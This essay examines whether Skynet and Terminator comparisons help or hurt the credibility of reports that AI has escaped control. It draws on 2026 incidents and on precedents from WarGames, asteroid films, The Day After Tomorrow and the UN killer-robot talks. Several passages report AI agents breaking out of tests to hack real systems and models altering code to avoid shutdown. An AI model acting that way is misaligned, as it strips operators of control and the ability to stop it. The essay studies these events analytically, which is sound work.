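# Science-fiction imagery and the credibility of reports that AI has escaped control

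## What Skynet stands for, and two views of what the comparison does

Skynet is the military AI in the *Terminator* films, a computer network that becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. Journalists, officials and ordinary readers use its name as shorthand for any machine that escapes human control. An AI agent built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, after the hack, Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* that July 22 had been nicknamed "Skynet Day". They added that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

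People who warn about AI have argued for years over whether such comparisons help them. Some think the comparison makes a true report sound like hype, which officials can then dismiss. Others think it lets anyone see at once why the report is alarming. For most of that time the argument was about a forecast, but by the summer of 2026 there were events to describe. The Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project with UK government funding, recorded more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). That count includes lies and ignored instructions as well as escapes.

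### The plot, and how much of it real episodes share

James Cameron's *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* in 1991. Skynet's story takes up a few lines of dialogue. The United States hands its strategic defence to a computer network, which goes online on August 4, 1997 and learns very quickly. At 2:14 a.m. on August 29 it becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by attacking Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die. The survivors then fight a long war against machines, during which Skynet sends a cyborg back in time to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. The cyborg, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, gets most of the screen time.

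People tend to misremember Skynet as hating humanity. On a podcast in 2021, Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, described stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the pseudonymous writer skluug (2022) went back to the films' dialogue and found no loathing. Skynet "saw all people as a threat" in the first film, and in the second it strikes because people are trying to switch it off. This is close to what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to remove whatever might stop it, and so may resist shutdown without any ill will.

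Unauthorised action is the one element of this plot that real episodes clearly share. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, covers disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. In each case, models went past the limits of a test and acted against real systems without specific authorisation. The evidence for a second element, resistance to being stopped, comes mostly from research settings. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili, a co-author of the think tank's work on the subject, described models that modify code to avoid shutdown.

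The rest of the plot has no counterpart in what IST's analysts described. They saw agents intent on completing the task at hand, or on appearing to complete it, with no broader goal. Their account doesn't require a machine that is conscious or hates anyone, and it involves no robot bodies or time travel.

A loss-of-control episode, then, is a real event in which an AI system takes consequential actions that its operators did not authorise and did not promptly stop. Some writers set the bar higher. Gruetzemacher (2026), who takes a definition from the International AI Safety Report, is concerned with systems that operate outside anyone's control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a spectrum. Its researchers drew 12 scenarios from 130 works, compared them by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt, and arrived at three degrees:

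- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control ends in human extinction.

Under a literal reading of that scheme, even Skynet is only a bounded case, because a resistance survives to fight it. The 2026 episodes were far smaller, and IST rated them Level 2 on its own scale, which runs up to Level 5. The word "Skynet" blurs these distinctions, and Apollo's researchers warn that treating different degrees of severity as the same risks overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious ones.

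### Frames, and why worry can part from belief

Calling a breach "Skynet" frames it by stressing some aspects of the event over others, which suggests what kind of event it is and who is to blame. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) distinguish framing from agenda-setting, in which the media influence which topics people think are important, and from priming, in which media content affects people's later judgements. They concede that the three are hard to tell apart in practice. A Skynet headline could plausibly work through all three.

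Framing an event as Skynet, though, makes the machine the culprit. SE Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, a newsletter essay from November, describes the same sort of event with a human culprit. In Gyges's account, there is no rogue AI, only AI that "someone forgot to turn off" and companies that should have been watching it.

People cite the film partly because they have few other examples. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics, argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that world-ending events in general are so rare that people are as likely to look for examples in fiction as in history.

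The Skynet comparison can affect how alarmed people are (worry), whether they think the report is true (belief), and what they do about it (action). The debate often confuses these three effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, noticed how widely worry and belief can differ. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he wrote that *The Terminator* "is not believed, but it is cognitively available". People who had seen the films did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. Yet when he raised the subject of very smart AI, they would object that it had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might cite a historical event such as the fall of an Italian city-state.

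Comparing an AI to Skynet could make the same reader more worried about a report and less likely to believe it. Worry depends a good deal on how easily people can picture the harm, and almost everyone can picture what Skynet does. Whether they believe the report depends more on how closely it resembles things that happen, and a film reference makes it resemble fiction.

Neither the Skynet comparison nor belief in the reports necessarily leads people to support action. In the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*, from September 2026, the columnist Steven Greenhut wrote that a British report on real incidents read like the scene before Skynet becomes self-aware. He did not dispute the incidents, but he argued that governments that struggle to reform the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles have no chance of controlling AI, and that new laws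 would only get in the way of its benefits.

### The discounting view

On the discounting view, science-fiction imagery makes a true report less believable, or less respectable to act on. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed a mechanism for this in late 2012, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. Academics at Cambridge had announced a project on threats to human survival. Newspapers illustrated the news with red-eyed robot heads, and one had a headline about a "Terminator centre".

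Sandberg starts from the premise that people usually judge by its surface whether a strange claim is silly, rather than weighing it. They may find it silly because it sounds absurd, has too few credible experts behind it, makes no practical difference to them, could make them look foolish if they took it seriously, or is politically unacceptable. They treat a message that merely resembles a silly one the same way, whatever its merits.

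Press coverage then reinforces itself. Editors like an odd contrast, such as staid old Cambridge and killer robots, and they illustrate the story with images everyone already knows, even when the researchers have explained that the real threat is of another kind. Outlets copy one another, and the next journalist forms an impression of the subject from the pictures. As a result, AI risk is seen as a matter for "boffins pondering terminators", while climate change is seen as a serious topic.

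Sandberg thought important people were often more susceptible than others to the social and political kinds of silliness, which is the part of the argument most relevant to governments. An official who backs a warning that comes to nothing can expect ridicule or lost standing, and a picture of a robot's head above the story presumably adds to that risk. False alarms, meaning reports of AI escaping control that prove untrue or badly overstated, add to it too. The historian Yuval Noah Harari came close to raising one in 2024, when he told American television audiences that OpenAI's GPT-4 had found a human worker online and tricked him into solving a captcha. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), called the story "wildly misleading".

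The comparison can also lead people to discount reports without ridiculing them. SE Gyges is "pretty sure we're not in a Terminator movie" because people can simply unplug the AI that exists now, though Skynet's operators also thought of unplugging it. When the film is the standard, real episodes start to look tame because none is as extreme as Skynet.

Other critics of the imagery make nearly the opposite complaint. Reason's *The Terminator*, a 2024 review, says that the films leave people more frightened of AI than they should be. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, James A. Lewis writes that the disaster films of the nuclear age shape thinking "in unhelpful ways" and that exaggerated fear leads to bad policy. If they are right, the imagery is too persuasive. Lewis dismisses talk of AI doom as nonsense, but his grounds are a long list of predicted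 catastrophes that never came. He could make that argument if the films didn't exist, so his dismissal doesn't show that the imagery leads people to discount warnings.

### The legibility view

On the legibility view, science-fiction imagery lets people grasp quickly that a report is alarming. Its bluntest advocate is skluug, whose essay reached a wider audience on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI risk. In it, skluug first disclaims any relevant expertise, then responds to Piper's appearance on a podcast. The host, Matt Yglesias, had asked whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was "for real", and Piper had replied that AI risk does not look much like the film and that "crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on it. In skluug's view, the better answer was yes, except for the time travel.

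The case rests on the premises that people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. These premises make rogue AI a plausible story, and they also worry the researchers. A listener who brings up *The Terminator* therefore already understands the main point. An expert who answers that it is nothing like that makes the listener feel stupid and discards a sound starting point. If the expert then describes machines wiping out humanity, the listener may well suspect the expert of being evasive. The denial also won't make the subject sound sane, because much of what people find silly in the film is that an AI exterminates humanity, which is exactly what the expert needs to convey.

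skluug cites asteroids as a precedent. The philosopher Toby Ord has recalled that a comet's impact on Jupiter made the news, that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, and that these events coincided with lasting bipartisan support for work on asteroids. The case suggests that films can help build support for work on a real risk, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the collision, which had already caught people's attention. Ord was also not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

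Readers of the Forum objected to skluug's first essay, and skluug conceded some points in a second, *followup on terminator*. A commenter named Mauricio pointed out that many messages reach busy people who must decide quickly whether an idea deserves attention, and that machine-learning engineers and policy staff are already sceptical. Mauricio thought "no, not like Terminator" was the better answer for them. Another commenter, Gavin, objected that the film presents androids as the danger, when the danger is the intelligence, with or without a body. skluug agreed that this was the most glaring hole in the first essay.

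Aryeh Englander reported a more favourable effect from his own experience of explaining AI risk. When listeners thought of the film, the risk seemed no less plausible to them and felt more "viscerally real", especially if he immediately pointed out how it differed from the film. One advocate's impression of his own conversations is weak evidence, but it is a clear example of what the legibility view predicts, which is that the comparison increases worry without reducing belief.

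### What would count as evidence

These writers were mostly arguing about a forecast, which an audience can judge by little except its plausibility. A report of an actual breach comes with logs, a victim and perhaps a company's admission, so the comparison with Skynet probably has less effect on whether people believe the breach happened and more on how serious they think it was. Evidence about long-range warnings may therefore not apply to reports of breaches.

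Researchers can test the two views by measuring whether people believe a report, understand it and are willing to act on it. Measuring worry isn't enough, because someone who holds the discounting view can agree that Skynet is frightening. The clearest evidence from the public would come from a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a text and compare their answers. Suppose half the readers see a plain account of a real episode and half see the same account with Skynet in the headline. If the Skynet group finds the account less credible, or thinks that a minister who acted on it would look foolish, that supports the discounting view. If the Skynet group can more readily explain what is alarming about the episode, and believes the account just as much, that supports the legibility view. Readers could also grasp the danger faster but believe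 the account less, which would partly support both views.

A content analysis, which counts and classifies what news items say, can show how common the imagery is and whether it tends to appear with sober reporting or with mockery, but not how readers interpreted it. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it". Even if that is literally true, the institute may have gained an audience because of those pictures or despite them.

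Officials rarely take part in experiments, so evidence about them comes from what they say and do. An official who shelves a well-documented warning, saying it sounds like a film, is evidence for discounting, while one who orders an inquiry and cites the film is evidence for legibility. Either case alone is weak evidence. An official who dismisses a warning as "science fiction" may have had other reasons to refuse, and the most alarming events tend to attract both the imagery and a government response, even if neither causes the other. Much stronger evidence would be the same officials responding differently to similar warnings, some with the imagery and some without.

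The public, journalists and officials have different things at stake, so a finding about one group does not settle the question for the others. A reader who takes a report too seriously spends an evening worrying. Sandberg observed that a journalist can print a story that looks silly if it isn't dull, so imagery that makes a warning less dignified may still help it get coverage. An official can lose standing. The groups also influence one another. A minister who finds Skynet talk embarrassing may act anyway because voters are frightened. Skluug was counting on a similar effect, since he thought a large public effort on AI safety would need the average citizen's support.

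## Films and official attention before modern AI, 1983 to 2004

Long before any company disclosed that an AI had broken out of a test, officials were dealing with other real dangers that the public knew from films. Three cases are well documented: computer break-ins after *WarGames* in 1983, asteroid impacts before and after *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* in 1998, and climate change after *The Day After Tomorrow* in 2004. Researchers surveyed audiences about the climate film, but the evidence for the other two cases is mostly what officials said and did.

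### WarGames and the directive of 1984

In *WarGames*, a teenager dials into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on June 3, 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews and papers in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next.

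The following Wednesday, Reagan was discussing arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress when he put down his notes and retold the film's plot at length. Some of the lawmakers hid smiles. Three months earlier he had called for laser weapons to shoot down Soviet missiles in space, an idea many people thought was crazy. Reagan finished the story and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

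After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on September 17, 1984. In it, officials warned that foreign powers were already breaking into the government's new computer systems on a large scale, and that terrorists and criminals could break in too.

Kaplan credits the film with a direct influence on policy, but the experts already knew of the danger it showed. Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese systems and reasoned that others could do the same to the United States. His friend Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had described the weakness of networked computers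 in an April 1967 paper. The CIA's archive dates a draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), to September 1, 1983. If that date is right, officials had a text within three months of Reagan's question.

Ware had helped with *WarGames*. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone, so they went to see him. He told them that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends.

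*WarGames* prompted Reagan to ask about computer security. Kaplan writes that policymakers had ignored Ware's concerns until then, and that Reagan's viewing of the film first brought them to the top of government. The government would probably have adopted some policy without the film. In June 1985 testimony, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, cited a House subcommittee's report on computer security from April 1984, five months before Reagan signed his directive. But *WarGames* had been out for ten months when that report appeared, and the subcommittee may have had it in mind too.

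Reagan had little to lose from the smiles, because he was president and was only asking a question, which commits a person to less than a warning does. (Forty years later, an aide would tell a similar story about President Biden and a *Mission: Impossible* film.) He also asked about the more ordinary half of the plot. In Kaplan's account, nobody asked about the part closest to Skynet, in which the NORAD computer keeps trying to win its simulated war with real missiles after the teenager has stopped playing.

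The directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving a spy agency that power and got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, that law, the Computer Security Act of 1987, left the NSA in control of military computers only. Brooks's objection was about who should act and had nothing to do with the film's silliness.

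### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

Well before the films of 1998, people laughed at astronomers who worried about asteroids. In The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, said of the early 1990s, "We had 'the giggle factor'". He recalled that people laughed and asked when the last impact had been. The last to do serious damage was in 1908, over a remote part of Russia. Yeomans thought people didn't take the threat seriously because they had never seen an impact.

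According to Washingtonian's *Inside NASA's Mission to Defend Earth From Deadly Asteroids* (2025), most astronomers thought for more than a century that asteroid collisions were too rare to worry about, until the geologist Eugene Shoemaker began studying an Arizona crater in the 1950s. In 1989 an asteroid narrowly missed Earth at about 46,000 miles an hour, and astronomers noticed it eight days later. Congress then asked NASA for a report on the threat, according to Motherboard, and NASA delivered it in 1992.

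In July 1994, fragments of Shoemaker-Levy 9, a comet that Shoemaker had helped discover, struck Jupiter over several days and left dark scars that astronomers photographed. The collision gave people who asked when the last impact had happened a recent example, though on another planet. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later wrote that it underlined that impacts are possible today.

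How much credit the films deserve for NASA's search for near-Earth objects depends partly on when Congress ordered it. According to The Planetary Report, a magazine for space enthusiasts, Congress told NASA in 1994 to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across within a decade. Scientific American's *Close Encounters of the Worst Kind* dates the instruction to 1998, the year both films came out. The two accounts may refer to different steps in a longer process. If the earlier date is right, the films came out four years too late to have caused the mandate. Even if the instruction came in 1998, Congress had been asking about asteroids since the near miss of 1989.

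A news report from the time also credits the films with little of the official attention to asteroids. In May 1998, when *Deep Impact* was in cinemas and *Armageddon* had not yet been released, The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* quoted a congressional staff member who worked on space as saying there had been "a number of 'fair warnings'". The newspaper's examples were craters, flattened forests and the comet that hit Jupiter.

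The same article describes a false alarm from March 1998, when the International Astronomical Union's Minor Planet Center warned that an asteroid might pass within 40,000 kilometres of Earth in 2028. Within a day, researchers had found older images of the asteroid and revised the expected distance to 950,000 kilometres. The reversal made headlines, but the staff member still thought the case for a search was sound. It may have helped that astronomers quickly corrected the error themselves.

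After the films came out, people who wanted more money for the search made use of them. In a statement on the impact hazard published by the Southwest Research Institute, the planetary scientist Clark Chapman used the comet in *Deep Impact* to show how large an object would have to be to threaten mass extinction. At a House hearing, TerraDaily reported, Representative Anthony Weiner argued that a country able to spend $100 million on a summer film could afford to give NASA what it needed. Ed Weiler, NASA's head of space science, replied that it was too early to extend the search to smaller objects.

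Money remained the obstacle long after Congress stopped laughing at the asteroid threat. AFP's *NASA pressed to avert catastrophic Deep Impact* (2007) reported that lawmakers had accused NASA of penny-pinching, and that an agency official answered that it could do no more with its existing resources and tasks. Congress told NASA to look for objects as small as 140 metres across, but had not funded the search by early 2010. In 2013, two months after a 17-metre asteroid struck Chelyabinsk in Russia, a congressman asked the astronomer Michael A'Hearn whether the United States could launch something to intercept an asteroid. A'Hearn said no, as even a small mission usually took four years from approval to launch, according to the exchange reproduced in *Asteroid impact avoidance* (2018). That year a private foundation was hoping to raise $450 million over 12 years for a space telescope to do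 the 140-metre search, according to Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress*.

In 2019 Jim Bridenstine, then head of NASA, still felt he had to bring up the giggle factor at a conference on planetary defence. The films had given speakers a ready comparison, but also something to distance themselves from. Slashdot's *Expect a Major Asteroid Strike in Your Lifetime, Says NASA Head* quotes Bridenstine as saying, "This is not about Hollywood, it's not about movies."

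### The Day After Tomorrow and its audiences

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, which opened on May 28, 2004, global warming shuts down the North Atlantic's ocean circulation and a new ice age begins almost at once. Climate scientists could not rule out the shutdown, but the ice age was close to impossible. According to *The Long Melt* (2015), the film drew more than ten times the news coverage of the 2001 report by the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists.

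In an essay named after the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, Anthony Leiserowitz recalls seeing the trailers and realising that the release would make a natural experiment. The National Science Foundation (2004) gave the project $98,000. According to the grant's summary, there were anecdotes about *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome*, but no one had yet studied empirically how films affect the public's sense of risk.

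Leiserowitz surveyed a national sample a week before the film's release and another after it had played for three weekends, then ran a third survey four months after the release. The second survey included extra filmgoers so that he could compare them with everyone else. Among people who had seen the film, 83 percent said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. More than 80 percent of filmgoers expected global warming to bring more intense weather within 50 years, compared with 72 percent of the others. Filmgoers were also more convinced that climate change was real, and more willing to support climate policy and change their own habits.

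People choose which films to see, which weakens the comparison. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but people already uneasy about the climate may still have been more likely to see the film. In a separate American poll from June 2004, reported in WorldPublicOpinion's *Eight in 10 Americans Support McCain-Lieberman Climate Change Legislation*, seeing the film made no significant difference to attitudes.

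In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, the British researchers Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned the same people before and after the film, which avoided comparing people who had chosen to see it with people who had not. They approached people at a cinema in Norwich over eight days in June 2004. Of the 404 who filled in the first half of a questionnaire before the film, 301 completed the second half afterwards. Only 5 percent had come out of interest in climate or environmental films; most had come because they liked the trailer.

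Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 61 percent didn't change their answer, 26 percent became more concerned, and 12 percent became less concerned. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, so some of the effect was a more general unease.

After the film, British viewers were slightly more worried about climate change but slightly less convinced that they would experience it. Lowe and colleagues write in their abstract that viewers found extreme events caused by climate change less likely, but the drop was in answers to a narrower question about how likely people were to experience climate change in their own lifetimes. The average answer fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Viewers also rated the likelihood of the sudden change shown in the film, at 4.34, but only after watching it, so there is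 no earlier figure for comparison.

A larger German study, *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), found a bigger drop. It compared answers from the same 1,118 filmgoers in six cities before and after they saw the film. The share who called a change in the global climate "very probable" fell from 41.8 to 25.7 percent. Most of those who moved away from that answer chose "rather probable", and outright doubters rose only from 9.1 to 11.4 percent. The researchers had expected the opposite. They speculate that viewers had pictured slow warming, saw an ice age instead, and transferred their doubts about the film to climate change itself. This is very close to what the discounting view predicts for Skynet. Yet the same viewers were more willing to act or to demand political action after seeing the film.

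Neither European study had a control group, and answering the same questions twice in an evening can by itself change people's answers. People's initial beliefs may also partly explain the contrast with the American results. In Germany, 91 percent already thought climate change probable, so that figure had more room to fall than to rise.

The film's effect on what people did is harder to trace. In Norwich, 44 percent of viewers said they would do more than they already did and another 25 percent would try some small things, while under 3 percent meant to join a group or lobby the government. When Lowe and colleagues brought 11 of the viewers back for discussion groups a month later, most of the urgency had gone, though one man was recycling more. In the United States, Leiserowitz and a colleague, Philip Solomon Hart, measured behaviour directly by tracking visits to six websites about global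 warming. Traffic was higher from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it, but some organisations missed the first week because they had waited until opening day to launch their sites.

Americans did become more worried about warming in the following years. Gallup found that the share who were highly concerned rose by ten points between 2004 and 2006, and by another five the year after. Gallup had found a similar rise between 1997 and 2000, during the debate over the Kyoto climate treaty, so it is hard to credit Hollywood with the later one. Congress never passed the McCain-Lieberman climate bill, which eight in ten Americans supported in the June 2004 poll.

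### Who could confirm the danger

In each case, officials or scientists could say the danger was real on grounds independent of the film. Latham knew what the NSA was doing to other countries' computers. NASA had its 1992 report and then the pictures of Jupiter. Climate scientists had decades of research, and some of them used the film as an opportunity to discuss it. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Beyond the Special Effects of "The Day After Tomorrow"* quotes Peter Frumhoff of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who called the instant worldwide cooling fiction but said there were important scientific facts at the film's core. Englander treated *The Terminator* in much the same way when he explained AI risk.

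Reagan had an answer from his top general within a week, but the Norwich filmgoers walked out into the foyer with a questionnaire and no expert to ask. One later complained that it was impossible to tell fact from Hollywood invention, and several said they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC. According to a commentary on TomDispatch, officials in Washington had briefly forbidden NASA scientists to answer press questions about the film. Access to an expert probably explains much of the difference between Reagan's reaction and the filmgoers'. A film can raise the question of whether something could happen, but viewers who have to answer it themselves may well judge the danger by the plot.

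Expert confirmation did not guarantee action either. NASA accepted that asteroids were dangerous but put other work first. Brooks overturned Reagan's directive without disputing the threat.

Three cases can't show how often any of this happens. People remember *WarGames* because a directive followed, while films that a president watched and forgot leave no record. The cases also differ in their audiences, which were one powerful man, a legislature, and the paying public. They show that a government can take a real danger seriously even when the film about it is far-fetched. They are a poorer guide to a danger on which experts disagree. A minister in the early 2020s who asked several advisers Reagan's question, but about AI, could have received opposite answers. Lewis, in his essay for CSIS, held that nuclear weapons were the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe.

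## The killer-robot talks at the United Nations, 2012 to 2018

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss whether to restrict or ban such weapons. In the early years, the press illustrated its coverage with pictures of the Terminator. The talks are the closest precedent for the dispute over Skynet and AI. Diplomats were considering binding rules, and opponents of a ban accused its supporters of spreading fears taken from Hollywood films. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, went to Geneva to study what role the films played in the debate.

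The comparison is imperfect because a weapon that attacks the people its operators sent it to attack is doing what they intended, whereas in a loss-of-control episode the system does something they did not authorise. Also, fully autonomous weapons were still mostly a forecast in 2014, while the hacking that worried Reagan's advisers was already happening.

### A treaty campaign under Terminator headlines

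Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, told reporters in 2008 that he could see no way for autonomous robots to distinguish combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. The next year the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers he had helped found, began raising the same concern. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. The organisation then led the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that launched in April 2013.

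Diplomats took up the subject within months. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held one each year from 2014 to 2016, then handed the work to a formal group of governmental experts.

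Carpenter's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), published on the political-science site Good Authority, describes the meeting of May 2014, where seventeen lawyers, roboticists and ethicists gave conflicting advice and delegates from 87 countries commented and asked questions. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters ran a similar headline with a picture from *The Terminator*. A few outlets used Cylons, the rebellious machines of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, and Mashable wrote that "the robopocalypse might be coming". In late August the UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, said that states should outlaw the weapons, and a stock photo of attacking Terminators accompanied the news.

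### Who brought up the films

Scholars of international relations often assert that popular culture shapes world politics, but they have seldom tested the claim by observing politics directly. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, her main study of the subject, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners in depth and observed key campaign events. She heard for herself what people said in Geneva, but her evidence about the campaigners' motives is weaker because it comes largely from the campaigners, who had good reason to want to appear serious.

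By Carpenter's account, no campaigner mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator on the floor of the 2014 meeting, and the speakers who did were on the other side of the debate. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view instead of "demonizing" the weapons, which Carpenter took as a jab at the NGOs. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks autonomous weapons may have humanitarian uses, said the NGO coalition's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". Outside the meeting, most of the science-fiction references came from the press and independent bloggers, as Carpenter had noticed the summer before in *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva.

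Sandberg's explanation of why people dismiss AI risk assumed that science fiction makes the subject look silly by accident, through lazy picture editors and hurried readers. In Geneva, some speakers used this effect deliberately. They could make a legal argument look childish by showing a slide from a film its proponents had not mentioned, and the campaign could hardly object without talking about the film.

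The campaigners responded by speaking differently to different audiences. In press releases they used "killer robots" because, they told Carpenter, ordinary people would understand it. With governments and military lawyers they said "fully autonomous weapons" and talked about proportionality, situational awareness and "meaningful human control". Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said the campaign had made clear in its first press release that it wasn't talking about the Terminator, and that it kept repeating the point. The campaigners also used humour, with a friendly, unarmed robot called David Wreckham as their mascot. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, thought science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" unless they brought it up, got it out of the way and moved on to the real world.

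Carpenter also suspected that the references helped people on opposing sides get along. When she began the research in 2013, she worked from a list of fiction's effects drawn up by the scholars Daniel Nexon and Iver Neumann. Fiction can determine a policy, when decision-makers who know little about a subject rely on films instead. It can inform people by supplying the loose general knowledge they bring to an issue. It can enable a policy by giving it a strong metaphor, or naturalise one by making similar political claims seem familiar. Carpenter found these effects hard to tell apart in practice and proposed adding another, which she called a "lubricant". By this she meant that a silly reference can ease an ugly or heated argument by making people laugh, and can remind those who disagree about high stakes that they share the same nerdy interests.

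She was referring to a *Terminator* video that Tom Malinowski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, made in a personal capacity. He posted it in January 2013 on Lawfare, a legal blog, during a dispute with several law bloggers over whether supporters of the weapons or supporters of a ban bore the burden of proof. By July, President Obama had nominated him to be an assistant secretary of state. The video evidently didn't end his career, and an official's fear of looking foolish may depend on who is making the joke, though one nomination proves little.

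If Carpenter was right that the imagery eases conversation, it helps opponents keep talking, an effect that neither the discounting view nor the legibility view accounts for. But the effect is on manners, and a delegate who laughs at a Cylon can still vote as instructed. Melzer's slide also shows how easily the same kind of joke becomes a put-down.

### Four myths about the campaign

In *The SkyNet factor*, Carpenter defends the campaign. She lists four beliefs that critics held about the campaign and science fiction, and calls each a myth. Her evidence against some of these beliefs is much stronger than her evidence against others.

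Carpenter uses the campaigners' founding documents to argue that they were reacting to military robotics and not, as critics held, to hype. The mission statement of Sharkey's committee doesn't refer to science fiction. Article 36, the first NGO to call for a ban, compared the weapons with existing sensor-triggered munitions, which can rarely distinguish soldiers from civilians. *Losing Humanity* examined trends in military robotics and their implications under humanitarian law. These documents are good evidence that the case for a ban can be made without science fiction. They can't show what first made the campaigners uneasy, because people wouldn't mention a childhood fear of a film in a mission statement.

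Carpenter also disputed the belief that the issue drew media attention because the campaign had put "killer robots" in its name. Journalists were using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to report on military robots by 2007, six years before the campaign launched, so the name didn't create the interest, though it may have added to it. In a 2013 post for Duck of Minerva, Carpenter wrote that the term did seem to affect coverage of the campaign, and she told a commenter that campaigners had chosen the label mainly to engage the media, "which seems to have worked".

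Her account contains the best evidence for the discounting view in the whole episode. When Sharkey's committee asked established disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because they worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. This comes from Carpenter's interviews and her book, so it rests on what campaigners remembered, but it was an unflattering thing for them to admit. The same worry appears in the earliest NGO statement on the weapons, where the writers concede that "some may dismiss" military robots as science fiction before insisting that they are coming. The groups that refused later believed in the danger enough to campaign against it, so the imagery apparently affected their estimate of what other people would think of them more than their own view of the facts.

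The third charge was that the campaign built its case on robot-apocalypse metaphors. Carpenter found that it "generally avoided" them apart from the label, and the legal vocabulary, the mascot and the silence about films in Geneva support this. She adds that when sympathetic writers' opinion pieces appeared under *Terminator* headlines, editors had usually chosen the headlines, sometimes to the writers' dismay. Still, the bibliography of her 2016 article lists a February 2014 piece by Wareham on the campaign's website, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Another piece by Wareham, published on Human Rights Watch's site a week before the Geneva meeting, is titled "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The campaign kept the films out of its arguments to governments but was willing to use them to win public attention. The label is also a large exception, since it was in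 the organisation's name.

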